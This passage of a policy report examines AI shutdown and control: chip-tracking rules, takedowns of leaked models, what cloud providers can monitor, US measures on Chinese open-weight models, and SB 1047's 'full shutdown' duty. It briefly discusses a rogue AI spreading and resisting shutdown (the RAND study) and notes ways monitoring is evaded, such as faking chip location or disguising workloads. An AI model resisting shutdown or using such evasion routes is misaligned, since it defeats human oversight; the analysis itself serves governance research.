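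The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Under its main requirement, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export or move within a foreign country, and would have to do so within a year of the bill becoming law (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and regular inspections of the buyer's site would count.

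The definition is broad enough that a switch like Petrie's might satisfy it, but the duty is to detect diversion, which an inspector with a list of serial numbers could do. The requirement also doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States. Rehman criticizes the bill for allowing "periodic" inspections, because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips before they arrive. The CAIS Action Fund sees the same flexibility as an advantage, because inspections would let customers keep their machines offline.

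In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relayed an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

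Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported that by July 2026 a move was under way to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, the last lawmaker whose approval the three measures needed was Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, who gave it on December 3. Congress had not yet passed the package the next day. Faisal writes that the Chip Security Act would lead to compulsory location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. Neither would be a duty to disable the chips, and no US law in force appears to impose one.

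On November 30, before Congress acted, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that already covers more than 100,000 data-center chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) noted that Nvidia had not said when the rule would start, which chips it covers or what would happen to a company that refused.

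One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a trusted server. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within one millisecond can be at most 100 kilometers away. Servers in several places can narrow down the area. According to Voltgrid News, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell neighboring data centers apart. Nvidia says only its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips support the signed reports that Fleet Intelligence relies on. Tech Times, a news site cited by Voltgrid, adds that a well-resourced adversary could fake a chip's location.

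Confirming a chip's location doesn't show which model it is running or who is using it, which is the bigger limitation for released weights. The chip may be where its export license allows, in the data center of a company that has rented it to someone else.

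## Halting copies held by other people and companies

For a model released in the usual way, stopping a copy means getting somebody other than the developer to act. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete the files, companies that rent out computers can cut off customers, and governments can order these companies or the holders themselves to act. These measures don't need special chips or a lock on the weights, so people can try them on models that are already public. There is already evidence of how well deletion by hosting sites works.

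### Withdrawn models that stayed available

On February 24, 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models only to approved researchers under a noncommercial license, and about a week later somebody leaked them on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. CyberScoop reported that people could easily download the model through various torrents. With a torrent, people who have a file send pieces of it directly to people who want it, so there is no central copy to delete.

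Users also put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta asked for its removal. In a notice to GitHub dated March 20, Meta (2023) reported a project that many other users had copied and alleged that all or most of the copies infringed its rights as much as the original did. GitHub therefore applied the notice to the whole family of 403 projects.

A site can act this way only if it records which project came from which, and GitHub had no control over the torrents. On June 6, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta that the leak had made the model "available to anyone, anywhere in the world", according to a press release from Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). Users had also run the largest version on a single data-center chip and a smaller one on a MacBook Pro.

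Meta's notice was a copyright complaint, which worked because Meta had never allowed the public to share the files. A developer that releases its model under an irrevocable license such as Apache 2.0 can't make the same complaint about people who follow the license. To get a dangerous model taken down, the developer would have to rely on the site's rules or a government order.

Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2 in April 2024, then deleted it a few hours later because they had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, as 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

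Commercial hosts also kept WizardLM-2 available. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, had launched it almost as soon as Microsoft announced it. In *Toxicity test results for WizardLM 2 8x22B*, the company acknowledged the withdrawal but still invited readers to try the model, which it labeled experimental. Another host, Novita AI, offers the model to customers on a page titled *Microsoft WizardLM 2 8x22B*. Both companies knew which model they were running and could have stopped it, so in their case the obstacle wasn't technical.

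In August 2024, the company Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. Stanford researchers had called a lightly filtered older version of Stable Diffusion the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, and one of them, David Thiel, wanted distributors to withdraw models that could still produce images of child abuse. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of models that nobody was actively maintaining. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) explored whether the abuse problem was the real reason.

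Stable Diffusion v1.5 is still on Hugging Face, although Runway took its own page for the model down. One user uploaded an archive copy after the removal, and another user's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes its page as a mirror of Runway's. The removal inconvenienced people who looked for the model at Runway's address and got an error. In a thread on Hugging Face's forum, *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, one of them asked for help, and another user replied with a link to a different page with the same content.

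In 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, banned models that imitated real people, after pressure from the companies that process its payments. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The payment companies evidently had power over Civitai, but they hadn't pressured Hugging Face in the same way.

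These cases probably make removal look somewhat less effective than it is. A model that disappeared because nobody saved it wouldn't make the news, and nobody measured how many people gave up when they found a dead link. Sites could also do more by calculating a short code from each uploaded file and blocking exact matches to a withdrawn model. But a derivative would have a different code, and other sites may not run the check.

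### What a compute provider can see

Deleting a file from a website doesn't stop a copy that is already running. A copy of a model the size of Kimi K3 is probably running in a data center, often on machines the user rents. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that compute providers (the companies that rent out these machines) could help governments regulate AI by securing models, keeping records, checking what customers do and cutting off those who break the rules.

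Rented computing is easier to stop than computing on a chip that somebody has bought. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* points out that a provider sells access only from moment to moment and can restrict it or shut it off at any point. The provider can do this without the customer's cooperation or a switch built into the chip.

The difficulty is knowing whom to cut off. Heim and colleagues drew on providers' privacy policies and on interviews with six of them to work out what these companies know about their customers:

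| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, login location | Yes, though customers can falsify much of it | Who is renting the machines |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most computing the customer could have done |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the customer is probably training a model or running one |
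| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | The same, more precisely |
| The customer's code and data | No, by design | Which model is running |

Heim and colleagues therefore rated closing an account as "highly feasible" and stopping a particular model as currently impossible unless the provider looks at the customer's code or data. Providers promise not to look without permission, except to keep their systems working or when the law compels them. If a government told a cloud company to stop K3, the company could list the customers who rented enough chips to run it, but its ordinary records wouldn't show which of them were running K3 rather than another large model.

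Even the general type of work is hard to identify with certainty. In one study, software trained on records from more than 3,000 jobs at a research computing center identified AI work with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But researchers had mostly run those jobs themselves, on a few kinds of equipment, and Heim and colleagues warn that a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. If the errors were spread evenly, a check on 1,000 innocent customers would wrongly flag 50. Customers could also disguise their work, though this would probably slow it down.

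Heim and colleagues designed the proposal so that providers would watch only the few customers who rent tens of thousands of chips to train the most advanced models. To cover K3, which can run on as few as eight chips, providers would have to watch a great many ordinary businesses, and the paper's argument that its scheme would intrude on only a handful of large companies would no longer hold.

A host that advertises access to K3 has to know that it is running K3, so an order to stop would be simple to carry out and easy to check. Heim and colleagues leave such services out of their definition of a compute provider. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) also distinguishes platforms that serve a model from businesses that rent out hardware. It suggests that automated systems on the platforms could keep and inspect records only when something signals a particular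 kind of misuse. When customers run their own models on rented hardware, checking the content of their work might require advances in confidential computing.

Confidential computing could help or hinder a shutdown. A customer could use the signed reports from a trusted execution environment to prove which model was running without showing the provider anything else, and the provider could refuse machines to anyone who didn't supply this proof. Without that requirement, the hardware would just make the customer's work harder to see. Heim and colleagues present confidential computing partly as a way to ensure that governments can't force providers to hand over confidential data.

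Providers would also need a clear legal duty to act. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report any who trained very large models. Heim and colleagues noted at the time that the order gave no explicit authority to stop even a foreign customer from training a model that might later prove harmful. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 1047 would have placed shutdown duties on operators of large computing clusters as well as on developers.

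More recent work is slightly more optimistic about the technology, but not about stopping determined opponents. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the use of providers' billing records as possible today, along with automatic recognition of workloads where customers cooperate. A later paper, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), assesses 20 ways to monitor or control models while they run. Major companies already sell or use the basic technology for 15 of them, but the paper rates none of the 20 as adequate against a capable state running the model itself. Further training could remove controls inside a model, but controls on the platform could survive it, because a cloud company can close an account whatever its owner has done to the weights.

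These ratings are one person's judgments. A second rater independently scored seven of the 20, agreed on five and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two.

### Machines that no provider controls

Ansari's hardware paper notes that a cloud company's records don't cover machines on a customer's premises and that nobody combines records across companies, so a customer whom one provider turns away can divide the work among several others, some of which may be in countries with different rules. Heim and colleagues thought that a country acting alone would push risky projects toward places with less oversight, and they wanted an international agreement modeled on the rules against money laundering.

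Smaller models don't need a cloud provider. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) notes that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on home computers, outside any monitoring by a cloud company. Gomes argues that restricting access to open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative may move their use where nobody can observe it.

His evidence for this is suggestive. In a 2025 survey by the research company Gartner, 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their organizations had prohibited. That shows how often people ignore a ban at work, but breaking an employer's rule is much less serious than breaking the law, and the survey doesn't show that bans increased total use.

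A few governments could, however, affect most of the places where anyone can run a very large model for many users, if they agreed to. Gomes cites a study in which only 30 countries had public cloud facilities with the graphics chips used for AI, and the United States and China had nearly as many of these facilities as all the others combined. He also reports that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, and China about 15%. Gomes himself uses these figures to show how dependent other countries are.

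### A thousand holders

Suppose that 1,000 people and companies hold a copy of a model when a shutdown order arrives. Each one stops with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. These numbers are invented, and 99% is probably generous. On average,

1,000 × 0.01 = 10

copies keep running. The chance that none does is

0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004

or about 0.004%. To get even a 50% chance that every copy stops, each holder would have to comply with a probability of about 99.93%.

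Real holders don't act independently. Those in a country that rejects the order might all keep running their copies, and those who rent from the same cloud company might all stop at the same time. The number of remaining copies could also grow again, because any holder can share the file.

But copies differ enormously in how much they are used. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 holders are commercial hosts, that they account for 95% of all use, and that all of them obey. The other 980 share the remaining 5% equally, and about ten of them ignore the order. The use that continues is

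10/980 × 5% ≈ 0.05%

of the original amount, although ten copies are still running. For a model like K3, an uneven distribution of this kind is plausible, since few holders have enough chips to serve it efficiently. It's less plausible for a model that fits on a home graphics card.

Whether this counts as a successful shutdown depends on the danger the model poses. If the worry is fraud or propaganda in huge volumes, stopping the 20 hosts prevents nearly all of the harm. But the shutdown has failed if one patient person with one copy could design a biological weapon, and people who would try that are especially unlikely to obey the order.

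### What governments can order

A government can ban the use of a model, order sites and cloud companies to remove it, or seize the machines that run it. These measures work best against people who are easy to find. A company with an address and customers has a lot to lose from breaking a ban, but the authorities may never learn of someone running a copy at home.

Seizing machines requires finding them first, and even large quantities of hardware can stay hidden for months. According to Gomes, the US Justice Department broke up a network that had used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Unlike those chips, model weights can be sent across borders over the internet. Seizing a machine also removes only the copies stored on it.

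The arrival of K3 in July 2026 made this a public argument in the United States. Officials had already been considering action against Chinese AI companies for some time. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a panel of several agencies had approved adding the AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. The administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

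On July 20, Axios reported that officials were again discussing how to limit American use of Chinese models. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarized the report as describing a mixture of purchasing rules, regulatory pressure and security warnings that might make an outright ban unnecessary. 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Tech), in *Kimi崛起触发监管升温，美国酝酿封堵中国模型* (2026), gave more detail about plans that the government had considered earlier:

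| Plan | Intended effect |
|---|---|
| Put Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List | American companies would need a license to get or use the laboratories' technology |
| Issue security warnings from the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office | Companies might avoid the models, though no law would require it |
| Issue an executive order on hosting | American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for incidents |
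| Write a Commerce Department rule on supply-chain security | The department could restrict Chinese open-weight models directly |

None of these took effect, because some officials feared that heavy regulation would hold back innovation. The order on hosting is the most relevant to a shutdown, since it would have pressured the companies most able to run a large model for many people, but it would have done little about private copies. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, noted that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce.

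When Axios published its report, Moonshot had launched K3 but not yet released its weights. Moonshot released them a week later, on July 27, and developers worldwide, including in the United States, could then copy, modify and distribute the model, as Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*. Until then, the US government might have cut off most American use by blocking Moonshot's service, but it had no authority to stop a Chinese company from publishing the weights.

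### The letter and Amodei's reply

Much of the American technology industry opposed restrictions. Companies including Nvidia and Microsoft supported an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, published on July 24. ComplexDiscovery counted 77 signers early on, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by August 2. Anthropic did not sign. Google and OpenAI initially stayed out but later signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

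The letter argues that closed models aren't automatically safe, because outsiders can break into them or misuse them, and they can fail in ways that nobody outside the company can detect. It also argues that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure." With open weights, it says, many researchers can look for faults and develop safeguards, and customers can avoid depending on one supplier. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 a month earlier somewhat supported that last argument, and Willison thought it made the signers' concern about government limits reasonable.

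Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27, the day Moonshot released K3's weights. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. But he thought open-weight models could pose a higher risk than closed ones, because safeguarding them or monitoring their use is very hard, and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn." In his view, banning US businesses from using them would not reduce this risk, since legitimate US businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning cyberattacks or biological attacks.

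He proposed three other measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment away from China, stopping large-scale distillation of American models, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. He added that testing would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would have to take part.

He also disagreed with the letter's claim that open models help defenders more than attackers. He thought that in biology, an attacker with a capable enough model might act quickly while a defense took years. He wanted tests to settle such questions.

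Masnick (2026) was unconvinced, and in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* he described distillation as an ordinary way of learning from other people's work. He thought restrictions on open models would lead developers to build on foreign ones instead. Amodei acknowledged Anthropic's commercial interest when he wrote that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. But many of the letter's signers have interests too. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips people use to run open-weight models.

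Amodei's point about withdrawal is consistent with what happened to LLaMA, WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion. His claim that a business ban would do nothing about misuse is a little too strong. Some people who would misuse K3 don't have eight suitable chips and would have to pay a host for access. A ban covering American hosts would leave them fewer choices. They could still use a foreign host or a smaller model, so the effect on misuse would probably be modest, and most of the burden would fall on lawful businesses.

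### What has been decided since

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the United States had neither banned Chinese open-weight models nor put their developers on the Entity List over distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in July that the government could sanction foreign companies that stole from American models through distillation. Instead, Anthropic introduced its own defenses in October and reported that they had reduced by 90% to 99% the amount of its models' reasoning that others could extract. David Sacks suggested that such measures might reduce the need for the government to step in.

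Congress has focused on what the government uses. A House bill introduced on October 1, the China FIREWALL Act, would bar federal agencies from buying or using AI models made by "foreign entities of concern." It would also cover software built on those models, so an American company whose product relied on K3 could lose its federal customers. Agencies would have to remove such software from existing systems, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

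The Senate's version of the annual defense bill would require the Defense Department to prohibit models from a list of Chinese companies that includes Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The ban would also cover derivatives, defined as models substantially derived from a restricted one by further training, distillation, compression or merging. Some derivatives would be especially hard to identify, since a model trained on another's answers may contain none of the original weights. Both measures were still proposals when Zhou wrote.

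Zhou expects that such rules could make contractors and regulated companies cautious about Chinese models well beyond government work. But neither proposal would require a private person, or a company with no government business, to delete anything.

### Global force as a last resort

If orders failed and the danger were extreme, a government might consider acting on every computer at once. In a 2025 paper for RAND, Vermeer examined three ways to counter a rogue AI that had spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and AI systems built to fight it. He considered only options that the United States could in theory carry out alone, on short notice and with global reach.

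According to Deep News' summary, *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the study found none of the options reliable. It was highly uncertain whether they would work, and they would severely harm everyone else and risk provoking nuclear retaliation. The internet cannot be turned off from a central point, and losing it would devastate economies.

Vermeer was considering an AI that spreads and resists shutdown by itself, which is a different problem from a model file that people have chosen to keep. Shutting down the internet would work even less well against the file, because a downloaded copy runs without a connection.

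Gruetzemacher (2026) assumes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that some incidents will have no technical remedy. He distinguishes cases where regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those where it would be impossible. In the latter cases, he recommends investing in resilience right away, so that an AI nobody can stop has fewer systems it can attack.

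## California's SB 1047: what "full shutdown" said and what critics took it to say

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. Under the bill, a company planning to train a very large AI model would have had to write a safety plan, test the model for catastrophic risks and, before training began, be able to carry out a "full shutdown." Some people who worked with open-weight models feared this would require a kill switch in every copy they downloaded. Wiener and the bill's sponsors replied that the requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled. That was true of the bill that passed, but that spring's version gave critics good reason to worry.

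LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists twelve versions of the bill between February 7 and September 3. By June the bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of over $100 million. In an analysis for its June 18 hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that this threshold was roughly ten times the computing used for any model then in existence. So nobody had yet downloaded a model that the bill would have covered, and the argument was about future releases.

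### How the definition changed

| Text | What a full shutdown would stop | Key words |
|---|---|---|
| April 8 | All copies and derivatives, whoever held them | "within custody, control, or possession of a person" |
| June 5 | Copies and derivatives held by the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster, with an exception for standard licenses | "a nonderivative model developer or a person that operates a computing cluster" |
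| June 18 (committee proposal) | Training, the covered model, and derivatives the developer controlled | "All covered model derivatives controlled by a developer" |
| August 22 and final | Training, and only those copies and derivatives the developer controlled | "A covered model controlled by a developer" |

Read literally, the California Legislature's April 8, 2024, text covered a cloud company's copy and a student's copy alike, because every copy is in somebody's possession. The bill defined "person" to include individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organizations, so it arguably left out only copies held by government agencies. The definition of "full shutdown" required copies to stop operating but did not require anyone to delete them.

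A developer that kept its model on its own servers could have met this duty, but one that published the weights would have needed a way to revoke them remotely or the cooperation of everyone who had a copy. It could not have counted on either for weights released as plain numbers, so the safest way to comply would have been not to release them.

Wiener probably didn't intend this. The duty fell on the developer, and "a person" may have been loose wording meant to cover the developer's own machines, including rented ones. But a company deciding whether to publish a $100 million model would have had to plan for the literal reading too. Legislative staff had also used the critics' phrase. The Senate Judiciary Committee's (2024) analysis for an April 2 hearing described the duty as the ability to carry out "a full shutdown or a 'kill switch.'"

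Under the April text, the duty lasted only until the developer made a "positive safety determination," meaning that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. Another April 2024 print of the bill renamed this a "limited duty exemption." A developer of open-weight models would have found it hard to qualify, because the test counted capabilities that appeared only after outside experts had trained the model further, which anyone can do once the weights are published.

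On June 5, the legislature replaced "a person" in the definition with the developer of the original model and operators of computing clusters, so the definition no longer covered the student's copy. The California Legislature's June 5 text (2024) also added an exception for models that people held under standard license terms, meaning that the developer neither chose at its discretion who could have a license nor negotiated the terms with each holder. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* links the exception to open-source supporters' worry that only closed models could be fully shut down.

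The exception would have fit a release like Llama 4, whose standard license is open to anyone who accepts its terms. Other cases were less clear. Meta offered the first LLaMA only to researchers it approved, which looks like a discretionary license, and people who got the leaked copies had no license at all. Kimi K3's license requires some large companies to negotiate a separate agreement. Under the June 5 text, the exception might have protected small users of a similar release but not the large hosts, whose copies would still have counted if they ran on a computing cluster.

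The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, called the new exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and insufficient. The committee quoted the complaint in its June 18 analysis and proposed a simpler definition. The committee wanted developers to be able to build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model, "rather than the model itself." A developer that could turn off its own servers would have had the capability, so special chips were not required.

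The proposal was still unclear in two ways. It defined a full shutdown as stopping "any" of the three items in the table, so a developer could arguably have met it by halting training and leaving the finished model in use. Also, only the third item, derivatives, was limited to what the developer controlled, while the second was simply "A covered model." The proposal counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, which suggests that the limit applied to ordinary downloads, but a nervous reader could have wondered what the second item added.

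Both problems were gone by August 22. The California Legislature's comparison of the August 22 and final texts (2024) shows that both versions defined a full shutdown as stopping "all" three items, and that the limit to copies "controlled by a developer" now applied to the covered model as well.

As the definition narrowed, the duty expanded to cover more developers. In June the committee also proposed removing the limited duty exemption, partly because it would have required developers to judge a model's safety before the model existed. The final bill required every developer of a covered model to be able to shut it down, however safe the developer expected it to be. But the developer only had to be able to stop its own copies, the first of the five meanings of shutdown.

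### What the developer would have had to stop

The California Legislature's final text (2024) doesn't define "controlled." The word clearly covers a copy on the developer's own servers and clearly excludes one that a stranger has downloaded. Copies on a partner's servers are harder to classify. The April and June 5 definitions included computers "remotely provided by agreement," but the final one dropped that phrase. When Anthropic asked Amazon to revoke access to Claude Fable 5 in 2026, Amazon did so within hours. A court might well have treated a copy hosted by a partner that acts on such requests as controlled by the developer, particularly if a contract required the partner to comply.

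The definition would not have covered stolen copies once the thief had them, so developers would not have had to be able to shut those copies down. The bill would instead have required developers to protect their models against theft and to report any theft to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning about it.

The final text listed four kinds of "covered model derivative":

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
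- a copy that someone had modified in ways unrelated to fine-tuning (further training on new data)
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ calculations
- a copy combined with other software

The bill counted an unmodified copy of a model as a derivative, which may seem odd. Earlier versions had done so too, but they exempted derivatives from most of the bill. The committee noticed that a developer could therefore train a model, copy it to different machines and claim the copy was exempt. Its solution was to keep the broad definition but make developers responsible for derivatives as well.

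The entry for fine-tuned copies also had a badly worded cost condition. It referred to fine-tuning of up to 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. If the condition applied to the fine-tuning actually done, a version fine-tuned for $1 million was not a derivative under this entry. It wasn't a new covered model either, because that required at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations of fine-tuning. A developer might then have argued that it didn't need to be able to shut down its own cheaply fine-tuned products. The wording was probably a drafting mistake. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model.

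Under the bill, anyone else who fine-tuned a published model heavily enough to pass both thresholds would have become a developer and would have had to be able to shut down the copies they controlled. This requirement would not have applied to a hospital that adapted the same model for a few thousand dollars.

The final text also required developers carrying out a shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate," the risk that stopping the model or particular derivatives could disrupt critical infrastructure. This clause addressed a danger that O'Brien, Ee and Williams had raised in 2023, that a sudden withdrawal could kill people in some industries. But it was weaker than the contractual fallback they had proposed, because a developer could have complied by considering the risk to a hospital and then switching the model off anyway.

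The bill left developers to decide when a shutdown was necessary. Each safety plan had to describe "in detail" the conditions that would lead to one. According to the sponsors' summary, the bill didn't prescribe a method, so a developer could have blocked requests, stopped the inference program or cut the power.

Under the June 5 text, a judge could also order a full shutdown, or order the deletion of a model and its weights in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For violations before 2026, the judge could not order deletion and could order a shutdown only if the threat was imminent. The law firm Orrick (2024), summarizing the bill on July 19, described orders to modify, shut down or delete models and derivatives "controlled by developers." The final text no longer mentioned deletion and let the attorney general seek an injunction or other appropriate relief.

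### The separate duty on computing clusters

Besides requiring developers to be able to stop their own models, SB 1047 used the words "full shutdown" a second time, for companies that own large computing clusters. These companies had to be able to stop a customer's machines, whoever had made the model running on them.

The bill defined a computing cluster as a set of machines that could be used for AI training, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10²⁰ calculations per second. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations per second at the 16-bit precision often used in training:

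10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000 chips

Fewer chips would be enough at lower precision, because each chip runs faster. The duty therefore fell on the largest data centers, not on a university with a few racks of servers.

The spring versions required operators to be able to carry out a full shutdown "in the event of an emergency." Combined with the April 8 definition, this made little sense because, read literally, it would have required a cloud company in California to be able to stop every copy of its customer's model in the world. In June the committee proposed applying the duty to the computers instead. The final text dropped the mention of an emergency and required operators to be able to shut down "any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control."

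This requirement covered running a model as well as training one, and it wasn't limited to covered models. If a customer had downloaded another company's weights and was running them on the cluster, the operator would have needed to be able to stop them, even though the developer couldn't. In that respect, the bill did provide for stopping copies held by other people. The operator wouldn't have needed to work out which model a customer was running, because it could turn off the machines without knowing what was on them.

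However, the duty applied only when a customer used enough computing "to train a covered model." Someone who only wanted to run a published model would normally use much less. Suppose a company rented 64 H100s to offer a large model to the public. Running at their full theoretical speed, they would do 6.4 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and reaching the training threshold would take

10²⁶ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 1.6 billion seconds

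or about 50 years. The bill set no time limit for this test, so a very literal lawyer could have said that even 64 chips were sufficient eventually. The more natural reading is that operators had to prepare for customers able to train a covered model in a practical amount of time. A host of that size would then have been outside the duty.

Operators had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, but the bill didn't specify when to do so. They also had to identify these large customers, assess whether each intended to train a covered model, and keep records for seven years. An operator faced a penalty of at most $50,000 for a first violation and at most $10 million in total for related violations. A developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or $10 million if that computing cost $100 million.

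### Critics who expected a kill switch

The California Chamber of Commerce made this objection for a coalition of trade associations while the June 5 text was current. It wrote that developers would have to "build 'full shutdown' capabilities into their models," which would impede open release. This assumes that full shutdown means remote revocation, or something like it. The spring text had supported the concern, since a developer would have struggled to stop strangers' copies any other way. The June 5 text mostly did not support it, because that version no longer covered copies held by ordinary users and had added the exception for standard licenses. The Chamber also called that exception hard to interpret, which was a stronger objection.

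Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, made the best-known version of the argument in *Fortune* on August 6. She wrote that the bill required a kill switch in every model above its threshold, and that programmers would hesitate to build on something that might later be deleted. She, too, was describing remote revocation of downloaded copies. The July 3 version of the bill was current by then. Seven weeks before her article, the committee had proposed limiting the shutdown of derivatives to those the developer controlled, and Orrick had read the July bill as limiting court orders in the same way.

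Li's prediction about programmers is plausible, because a mandatory shutdown switch would remove one of the main reasons for choosing an open-weight model. But her description of the bill was out of date, because it matched the definition the legislature had abandoned on June 5.

The committee had tried to settle the matter in its June analysis, writing that developers needed shutdown capabilities only for "rogue models they themselves control," and that the models people downloaded "will not contain an immutable kill switch." The sponsors were more precise in their summary, which matches the August text. They wrote that once a developer had released a model's weights, it did not control other people's copies, so it had no duty to be able to shut them down. Wiener also said this publicly, and said he had amended the bill to make it clear. The question still kept coming up, and in August the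 Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), which supported the bill, included an entry on what "shutdown capability" meant.

These replies were accurate about the later texts, but they would have been more persuasive with an acknowledgment that the original wording covered everyone's copies. Someone who read the bill in April and then heard in July that the kill switch was a misconception might reasonably have distrusted the explanation.

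### Objections that did not depend on shutdown

Most of the other prominent critics worried about what a developer would have to promise before releasing a model and what it might owe if someone later misused the model. Those objections could be sound even if the critics were wrong about shutdown or never mentioned it.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, wrote about the bill in his newsletter in early June, just as the June 5 text appeared. He listed shutdown capability among its requirements but focused on liability. He argued that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot ensure that no user will do serious harm with it. He wanted lawmakers to regulate harmful applications rather than the underlying technology.

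Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research company Answer.AI, also discussed the June 5 text that month, and distinguished between releasing a model and deploying it. Releasing a model means publishing its weights, while deploying it means using it in a product or service. Howard argued that a law regulating release would make it very hard to publish large models, because a developer can't guarantee how others will use the weights. He argued that regulating deployment instead could still control dangerous uses. His argument applies to any safety guarantee required before release, with or without a shutdown duty.

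Meta's objection was broader. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, told lawmakers in a letter that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses" and depended on standards that didn't exist. The European Audiovisual Observatory quoted the letter in an account of the bill written after a July 2 committee vote. The quoted passage doesn't mention shutdown. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, also opposed the bill in June, mainly because he expected it to harm innovation.

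Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned on a podcast in June that developers could go to jail. His warning had a narrow basis in the bill, which then required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. According to the sponsors' summary, the only criminal penalty had been for intentionally lying on that kind of statement, and the legislature had since removed it.

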